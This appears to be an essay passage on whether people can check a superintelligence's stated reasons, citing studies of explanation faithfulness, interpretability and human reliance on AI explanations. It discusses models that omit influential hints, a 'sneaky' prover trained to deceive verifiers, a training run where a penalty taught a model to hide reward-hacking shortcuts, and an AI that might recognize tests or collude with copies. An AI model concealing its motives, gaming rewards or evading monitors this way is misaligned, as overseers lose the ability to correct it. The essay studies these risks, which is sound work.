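*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, recounts that any formal proof can be converted into a longer one that a verifier can check by reading a very small part, chosen at random. This works because the conversion spreads any error through the new text. But the method only applies to formal proofs, and no formal proof can establish that ambulances will be forty minutes late.

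Small checks can also suit people better than large ones. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices by multiplying them directly, and who multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time. This person could have up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. Running Freivalds' test five times takes the same total effort and lowers that limit to 3.3%, but it also lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product from 94% to 91%. The success rates are assumptions, and the advantage disappears if direct multiplication is slightly easier than they assume.

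### Four claims about one road

The superintelligence's explanation for leaving the mountain pass open contains at least four claims, which need very different checks: that closing the pass would cause about fourteen deaths a year, that there is no better option, that fourteen deaths are worse than ten, and that this is why it left the pass open.

People can check a forecast against what happens. Timing ambulances around the lake is easy, but detecting a change in deaths takes much longer. Even if nothing else about the region changed, deaths would vary so much by chance that the engineers would need about six years with the pass open and six with it closed before the expected difference was twice its margin of random error. They would do better to test the superintelligence's forecasts on many roads together.

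The claim that no better option exists is easy to refute but hard to confirm. One better plan, such as putting steel cables on the worst bends, would refute it. Concluding that it is true because a search found no better plan would be another noseeum inference. Even with a complete list of plans, the engineers would face the conference organizer's problem, since there might be only one better plan among thousands of poor ones. A single measurement can sometimes rule out a whole class of plans. If every route around the lake takes at least forty minutes longer, any plan that closes the pass to ambulances will delay them by at least that much, unless it includes a helicopter.

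No measurement can settle how to weigh the deaths. Suppose the fourteen people who would die waiting for ambulances are mostly old, with eight years left on average, and the ten who would die on the pass are mostly young, with forty. Each year, leaving the pass open would save four more lives, but closing it would save 288 more years of life. The engineers can ask the superintelligence whether it counted lives or years, work out the result the other way, and see that the verdict depends on the choice. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments like this from their guarantees because there is no agreed truth to check against, so the people of the region would have to make this one themselves.

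People cannot tell from the road whether the superintelligence cared about ambulances or about trucks for its data center, so checking its stated motive requires evidence about the system itself.

The pass should stay open only if the first three claims all hold. If the engineers were 95% sure of each, and the three were independent, they should be only about 86% sure that the permission was justified. Very strong evidence for the forecast wouldn't make up for a weak case on the alternatives.

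### Peppers

The engineers could thoroughly check only a few of the superintelligence's permissions, so they would want to know whether those few are representative of the rest. Bergmann raises the same question about God's reasons when he doubts whether the goods we know of are representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a gardener who has never seen a hot pepper flower in early spring. The gardener can reasonably conclude that none do after growing many kinds, but not after growing only habaneros.

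People can trust a sample in this way if it is large and chosen at random, or if they have mapped the whole group and know what share of it they have seen. Neither is possible with goods, because nobody has a list of all possible goods and the ones we know of were not chosen at random. The engineers are in a much better position, since they can log every permission and sample the log at random.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 permissions, 200 of them bad, and a thorough check always exposes a bad one. If the engineers choose 20 at random, there is about a 1% chance that all 20 are good, but if the superintelligence chooses them, it can pick 20 good ones every time. The engineers would then get the same result whether the log held 200 bad permissions or none, so the result fails the discernible-difference test completely, even though they did the same work and every check was accurate.

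A superintelligence could also influence which cases get checked less openly, by recommending certain cases as especially instructive or keeping better records for the good ones. The engineers should therefore freeze the log before they draw the sample, and count missing records as failures.

If 400 of the 1,000 permissions concern effects a century away, which nobody can check, a sample of the other 600 represents only those 600. Bergmann's doubt applies fully to the 400, and for a worse reason than in the case of God, because a dishonest superintelligence would know which permissions it could safely lie about. The engineers could learn something about those 400 by working intensively on a few of the hardest cases, again chosen at random. But even if a fifth of the hard permissions were bad, three such cases would all look good about half the time.

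### Proofs that nobody has followed

In mathematics, people can now check some justifications completely without following them. The Kepler conjecture is the claim that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, were only 99% certain it was correct. In 2014 Hales and his collaborators finished a version that a computer had checked in full.

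A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its core can be small enough for people to inspect. The checker will almost certainly reject any purported proof of a false statement, so acceptance is strong evidence that the statement is true, even if a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, think this leaves out what matters most. They published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) after AI systems had solved major open problems in many fields. They don't dispute the solutions, but they argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop. They write that years of training also teach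 people to ask new questions.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. He noted that the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages of argument that no one mathematician can fully absorb. He wrote that interpreting what an AI produces may take many people working together, as it does with some human proofs.

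Nguyen is right that mathematicians have long relied on proofs no one person has mastered, but the medallists' complaint would still matter to the engineers in practice. Suppose they had a perfect guarantee that the pass should stay open this year, and next year a hospital opened on the far side of it. Engineers who understood that the reason was the ambulance delay would see at once that it might no longer apply, while those who had only the verdict would have to ask for another.

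### The statement and what people meant by it

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is what people had in mind. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to translate problems into logic for an automatic solver, describes several translation errors that can lead the solver to return a valid result about the wrong problem. The model may leave out a premise, reverse the direction of an inference, or write down a different problem altogether. It may also introduce assumptions that contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

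Suppose the superintelligence proves that no plan on its list would cause fewer deaths than leaving the pass open. The proof could be flawless even if the list left out the option of using steel cables, or if the formal definition of a death covered only people who die inside the region, excluding patients who die in a neighboring region's hospital.

Mathematicians can usually read a formal statement and tell whether it matches the claim they meant to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, however long the proof is, and its terms have settled meanings. A formal statement that the road should stay open would have to define a better option, a death caused by a closure, and much else. It might run to thousands of lines, too many for the engineers to follow whole. *Sequent-Prover* reports that training makes the translations more faithful to the original problem and less often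 empty, which helps, but somebody still has to compare each translation with the original.

### Training an AI to be checkable

Developers can also try to train an AI to write arguments that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions became so peculiar that human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each one, got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

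The researchers then trained two models in a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the prover's latest solutions.

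As training went on, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the figures for sneaky solutions came from a pilot study with design flaws. So training an AI to convince a small model can also make its work easier for people to check. It can also make AIs better at deceiving people, which is dangerous except when those AIs are used to test checkers.

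The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check anything. If so, the gap between people and a superintelligence might be too wide for this kind of training.

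Training a model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate, which the researchers called a legibility tax. The model that learned to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one that learned only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by splitting the job between two models. The solver learned only to find the answer, and the translator learned to turn the solver's work into a checkable argument. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a model they trained by a method similar to the older one got 22.3%. They note that this last score may be low partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

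All this training used problems with known answers, so the researchers could reward the helpful role for being right and the sneaky role for being wrong. Nobody has an answer key for questions about mountain roads. Also, an argument that people can check may not be the one that produced the decision. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, even if the translator got there by a completely different route. Translations met this standard 99.8% of the time.

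## Do AI explanations report what moved the system?

Kim and Lee's translator could write a flawless argument for an answer that the solver had reached another way. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) suggests treating a language model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, not as an account of how the model decided. A doctor could then weigh the model's evidence for a diagnosis regardless of how the model reached it. Yet the paper also says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise warns that a persuasive explanation can hide the ways a model fails.

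Each view is right about a different decision. A sound argument that the engineers can check is enough to settle whether the mountain pass should stay open this year, but it doesn't let them predict what the superintelligence will permit next. Suppose the region has a second pass, where five people die each year. Ambulances never use it, but trucks use it to supply the data center. Engineers who believed the explanation about ambulances would expect the superintelligence to close this pass. If it actually cares about the trucks, it will leave the pass open.

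Faithfulness can also matter for a single decision when people can check only part of the argument. In the earlier example, the superintelligence gave convincing explanations for 90 of 100 bad permissions. Suppose it made up 60 of these explanations, out of malice or kindness, and the other 30 were honest mistakes. If it always reported what had moved it, only those 30 would still be convincing. A convincing explanation would then raise the engineers' belief that the reason was good from 0.5 to 0.76, instead of to 0.51.

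### Planted hints

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its explanations. But researchers can create a known reason by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

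Researchers at Anthropic ran a larger version in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. The rate at which models mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

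These rates determine how much people can learn from an explanation that leaves something out. Suppose the engineers think there is an even chance that the trucks influenced the decision about the pass, and the explanation doesn't mention trucks. The table is based on the assumption that the system never mentions a factor that had no effect.

| Chance that the system mentions an influence it acted on | Belief that trucks influenced it, after no mention |
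|---|---|
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.43 |
| 39% (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.38 |
| 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

At 25%, the omission is very weak evidence that the trucks played no part, while at 89.9% it is fairly good evidence, though still far from enough to convince the engineers.

The rates depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of influence. Young describes another experiment, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A system that reliably mentions one kind of influence may therefore omit another, and nobody has measured the rate for trucks.

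Which text people read also matters. Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers to the user. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the influence and suppress it, though the gap could partly be because answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, engineers who read only the answers would miss much of what the reasoning contained.

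*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for mentions can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The objection has some merit, since a student who glimpses the answer to a problem and then finds a valid derivation may report every step truthfully. But the student has left out why they looked for a derivation of that particular answer. In these experiments the answer changed when researchers added the hint, so anyone trying to predict the model's next answer would want to know about the hint.

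### Four men and four women

Another weakness of hint tests is that better models are harder to fool. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will quit, or whom a driverless car should hit. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to a similar question, which differed in a few details, such as the patient's age. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

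gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the explanation would have cut their error rate by a third, from 30% to 20%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, all 18 models' explanations improved predictions of their answers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of wrong predictions. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But this randomness explains only part of the shortfall, since a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of about 78% for one model that scored 36%.

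The explanations might have helped only because any sensible explanation of an answer helps. To test this, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have such knowledge, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text. The advantage is real but small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In every family, explanations from a model with access to only the question and the answer provided at least 88% of the benefit.

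About 7% of explanations from leading models led all five predictors to the wrong answer, as did about 15% of those from the smallest model. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

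This is a small version of the engineers' problem, because GPT-5.2 was explaining why it had permitted a harm. Many philosophers would defend the principle it gave, but that principle didn't predict what the model did next. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ask an AI about what it permits, because explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

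Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that the models were concealing a bias, even though the example looks like a case of it. When the models predicted people's incomes, for instance, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did. The models seem mostly to have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts.

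These results are averages over cases in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say it is an important open question whether the results hold for a model that has such a reason, and that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The predictors were AI models, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped people.

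### 36 + 59

Researchers can also test an explanation by comparing it with what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps, or layers, before it produces each word. Researchers can sometimes match patterns in the activations to particular concepts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn in school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

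That explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can check that carrying the 1 gives 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model could give it without any motive to deceive. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. A superintelligence could likewise learn to manage roads from traffic data and to explain road closures from engineers' reports, and nothing would guarantee that its explanations matched how it made its decisions.

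On harder problems, the researchers found that Claude sometimes made up its work. When it needed the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step that its reasoning described. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

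Concluding that no calculation happened because the method found no trace of one is another noseeum inference. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so a calculation could in principle have gone undetected. The square root example supports the inference, because it shows that the method can detect an intermediate step. But the cosine calculation might have been of a kind that the method tends to miss.

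Intervening inside the model gives stronger evidence. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a pattern for Texas and then answered Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the answer became Sacramento. If the pattern had played no part in the answer, swapping it would probably have made no difference. This experiment passes the discernible-difference test without relying on anything Claude says about itself.

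### A penalty in the wrong place

People who find a misleading explanation will want to train the model to give better ones, but an accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

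Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

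If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Reasoning that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence that there was none. Someone who initially thought a shortcut was 50% likely should have lowered that estimate to 10% after seeing such reasoning early in training, but only to 27% at the end.

The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

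CORNEA explains why penalizing traces of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning makes that reasoning worse evidence. The reasoning is useful because a shortcut usually leaves a trace in it, but a model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving fewer traces. Suppose the engineers graded the superintelligence's explanations and trained it to earn higher grades. It could do so by permitting fewer harms for bad reasons or by explaining the bad reasons more convincingly. If it ended up with convincing explanations for all its permissions, good and bad, a convincing explanation would no longer be evidence of a good reason, and the engineers' belief would stay at 0.5.

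Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough. Young reports that when the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for answers that exploited hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases. But Mayne and colleagues tracked one family of models through training and found that its explanations may have become more faithful in the later stages. Training may therefore change how faithful explanations are, though not always for the worse.

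A capable model may also control what it writes in its reasoning without any training to hide things. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Turning activations into English

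Anthropic's researchers need hours to trace a single answer by hand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a faster method that translates activations directly into English.

It uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, produces an approximation of the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ. For three versions of Claude, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

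The method has helped researchers find faulty training data. Its descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the right activation, not that the description is true. A couple who call their blue mug "the red one" as an old joke can each ask for it and get the right mug, but a guest who overheard them would form a false belief about its color. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could similarly come to rely on false descriptions that identify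 the right activation. Training starts from summaries that Claude wrote and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from their style, which keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them accurate.

A reconstruction is not an independent check, as the critics say, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an experiment. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, it planned to end with "rabbit", according to the descriptions. The researchers edited them to say "mouse", computed how the rebuilt activation changed, and applied the same change to the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that experiments like this show a causal connection, but doubt that they establish what the activation means. For example, an activation that appears to represent the model's belief that people are testing it might represent only that the prompt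 looks artificial.

This would be a serious limit for the engineers, who want to know whether the superintelligence left the pass open for the sake of the trucks, not just that something related to trucks was active at the time. They could still use the descriptions as leads to investigate by other means, roughly as Anthropic does.

A description that omits the trucks would tell them less. Each of these translators reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a related tool, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can fail to mention a concept that is clear enough in those activations for a simple detector to find.

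### Training a system to report on itself

Developers could train a model to describe its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after a small amount of such training, models accurately described which inputs activated particular patterns inside them. Each model described its own patterns better than other models did.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that this advantage isn't evidence of introspection, because a model works with its own activations all the time, while a different model has to learn how to interpret them. This may well be correct, but it matters more to psychologists than to engineers. An explanation connected to a model's internal states can be useful without introspection, just as a fuel gauge connected to the tank is.

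It is hard to tell whether an AI's description of itself draws on its actual internal state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes an experiment in which models tried to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They did no better than when they judged the temperature of other models, so they may have been reasoning about how models generally behave, without any access to their own state.

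*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows how training can produce the same problem. When researchers rewarded a model only for correct reports about a signal inside it, the model learned to give the reports without using the signal, which they call causal bypass. A model could do this if it could usually infer the signal from something else, such as the wording of the prompt. Its reports would then be correct during training but wrong when that cue no longer matched the signal.

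The researchers fixed this by changing the signal themselves during training, so that the model could report correctly only by using it. In effect, this built the discernible-difference test into the training, because the model was rewarded only for reports that changed when the signal did. This is probably the most promising result for the engineers, but the signals were simple, and the researchers could set and verify them. Nobody knows how to set a superintelligence's reason for leaving a road open, so the engineers would have to hope that honest reporting about simple signals carried over to complicated motives.

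### Finding out about the trucks

Neither method would give the engineers evidence fully independent of the superintelligence. Self-reports come from the system whose honesty is in doubt. The verbalizer is an adapted copy of that system, so it might collude with the original, as a copy might in a debate. A copy that also cared about the data center might describe an activation about trucks as one about ambulances.

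If the engineers could find the pattern that represents the data center's supplies, they could suppress it and see whether the superintelligence still left the pass open. This intervention would let them learn something about its motive without relying on anyone's account or following the 30,000 small effects. But the pattern could be hard to find. A superintelligence might represent its reasons in concepts that have no human name, as AlphaZero seems to have done with some of its chess ideas, and its concern for the trucks might be spread over many patterns that seem to represent other things.

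There is little sign that this will get easier by itself as systems become more capable. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations became steadily more faithful as models got larger in one family of open models, but the companies' private models showed no clear trend. These experiments tested systems far weaker than a superintelligence, mostly on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so the engineers couldn't simply apply the percentages to the mountain road.

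The engineers could also follow Mayne and colleagues and test the superintelligence on imaginary regions, including one where the trucks have their own tunnel. If it closed the pass there, even though the ambulances still needed it, the engineers would know that the trucks had mattered. But it might recognize the test and answer as if it cared only about ambulances. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that today's models knew they were being evaluated, and a superintelligence would presumably notice more often.

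A real decision would be harder to fake. On the second pass, where five people die each year and ambulances never go, the system's stated reason and the suspected motive support opposite decisions. If it closed that pass, the data center would lose a supply route. A system that secretly cared about the trucks might still accept that loss to protect its reputation, but it would have to give up some of what it wanted, and do so again on every road where the two reasons conflicted.

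## Do explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones?

Even if the superintelligence's explanations always reported its actual reasons, the engineers would still have to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. An explanation helps with that only if it raises their acceptance of good decisions by a larger proportion than their acceptance of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which they accept good decisions divided by the rate at which they accept bad ones. If the ratio is 1, their acceptance is no evidence that a decision is good. If it is 2, their acceptance should raise belief that the decision is good from 0.5 to 0.67. To raise that belief from 0.5 to 0.99, the ratio would need to be 99.

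Accuracy can rise while this ratio falls. Suppose 95% of a system's decisions are good. Without explanations, the engineers accept 80% of the good decisions and 60% of the bad ones, so they judge 78% of all decisions correctly. With explanations, they accept 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. They now judge 91% correctly, but only because they accept nearly every decision from a system that is usually right. The ratio has fallen from 1.33 to 1.06, and they catch 10% of the bad decisions instead of 40%.

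### Following the AI more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Each person judged 20 cases, and for each case saw a description and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the people saw only this, while the rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in the style of neutral, persuasive or propaganda writing.

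One case was an executive who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income in all three styles and accounted for the short hours each time. It noted that executives often earn bonuses in the neutral version, suggested a high hourly wage in the persuasive one, and called the short hours "a strategic choice" in the propaganda.

People followed the AI significantly more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. The propaganda had a smaller effect, perhaps because it put some people off. But no kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. Since the AI was usually right, following it more often, whether or not it was right, should have made people slightly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, though, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more, which may explain why accuracy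 didn't improve.

Marusich and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers, so readers can't calculate the exact ratio. It clearly moved closer to 1, though, because people already followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and both rates rose by the same number of points. If the rates had been 80% and 60%, for example, adding five points to each would have lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.31.

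*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) does report the figures. In the study, 208 people each saw eight claims, such as "a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build". An AI gave a verdict on each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's level of certainty, another also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had relied on.

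People who had no explanation used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.05. The ratio was 1.93 for people given reasons for the verdict and 2.22 for people given reasons for the AI's certainty. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

The explanations changed how much people read. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more and the documents less. People can therefore rely on an explanation instead of checking, which did little harm here but would be dangerous if the explanation came from a system acting to avoid being checked.

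### AI judges that could see for themselves

An explanation might matter less to a judge who can see the facts directly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using 14 AI models as judges rather than people. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer. The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation.

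Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers on average. With an ordinary justification, they rejected only 30%, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, had about the same effect. The judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted 10% when the added text looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific.

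With explanations, the judges accepted 87% of right answers, up from 77%, and 70% of wrong ones, up from 58%, so the ratio of the two rates fell from 1.33 to 1.24. Cai and colleagues analyzed this with signal detection theory, which measures how well judges can tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily they accept any answer. They found that explanations made the judges readier to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

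With explanations, Cai and colleagues' judges rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. A rejection became better evidence that an answer was wrong, because judges went from being 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to 2.4 times as likely. But an acceptance became weaker evidence that an answer was right, so the change would be little help to engineers who mostly receive acceptances.

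A judge that has become too lenient can try to be stricter. When the researchers told ten of the judges to decide conservatively, the judges rejected about a quarter more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments, although one judge got slightly worse. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. On 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer with 93% accuracy by themselves, persuasive arguments still cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations.

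### A path through the maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, unless the AI draws the path for them to follow. Most explanations don't make the answer easier to check in this way. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime may list the factors that most affected its prediction, such as age. Even if the list is completely accurate, nobody can tell from it whether the prediction is right.

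Fok and Weld sorted 29 experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In the five where they could, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, there was no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce it without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, already knowing the results.

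Their account also explains how a poor AI can be useful. If an AI is right only one time in ten but people can always tell when it is right, someone who gets half the questions right alone will get 55% right with its help.

What makes an explanation checkable depends on the question. If an AI draws a path through a wall, that doesn't prove the maze has no exit. To tell which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each of them, so an explanation that gives only one is incomplete. An explanation for leaving the mountain pass open is incomplete in the same way if it ignores the option of steel cables.

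In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a form of help that made people more accurate when an AI assistant was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. People judged whether sentences written by another AI were accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant had low confidence. Some people saw only the assistant's search results and the word-for-word quotations it had selected from websites, without its reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's verdict was right, these people scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people who had no help. When its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%.

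People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations reached 86% accuracy when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without help. The quotations alone were less convincing than the fuller explanation but were better evidence.

The table compares the three studies for which a ratio can be calculated. In the figures for Jain and colleagues, people count as accepting the AI's verdict if they reached the same one, and all their errors on cases the AI got wrong count as agreement with it. The tasks differ, so the ratios are comparable only within each study.

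| Study and what the judges had | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Belief after acceptance, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues: no explanation | 73% | 36% | 2.05 | 0.67 |
| Same study: reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| Same study: reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 2.22 | 0.69 |
| Cai and colleagues (AI judges): no explanation | 77% | 58% | 1.33 | 0.57 |
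| Same study: ordinary justification | 87% | 70% | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Jain and colleagues: no help | 71% | 39% | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Same study: search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 2.20 | 0.69 |

None of these ratios is anywhere near 99. Even the quotations, which clearly helped, made acceptance only slightly better evidence.

### What makes an AI persuasive

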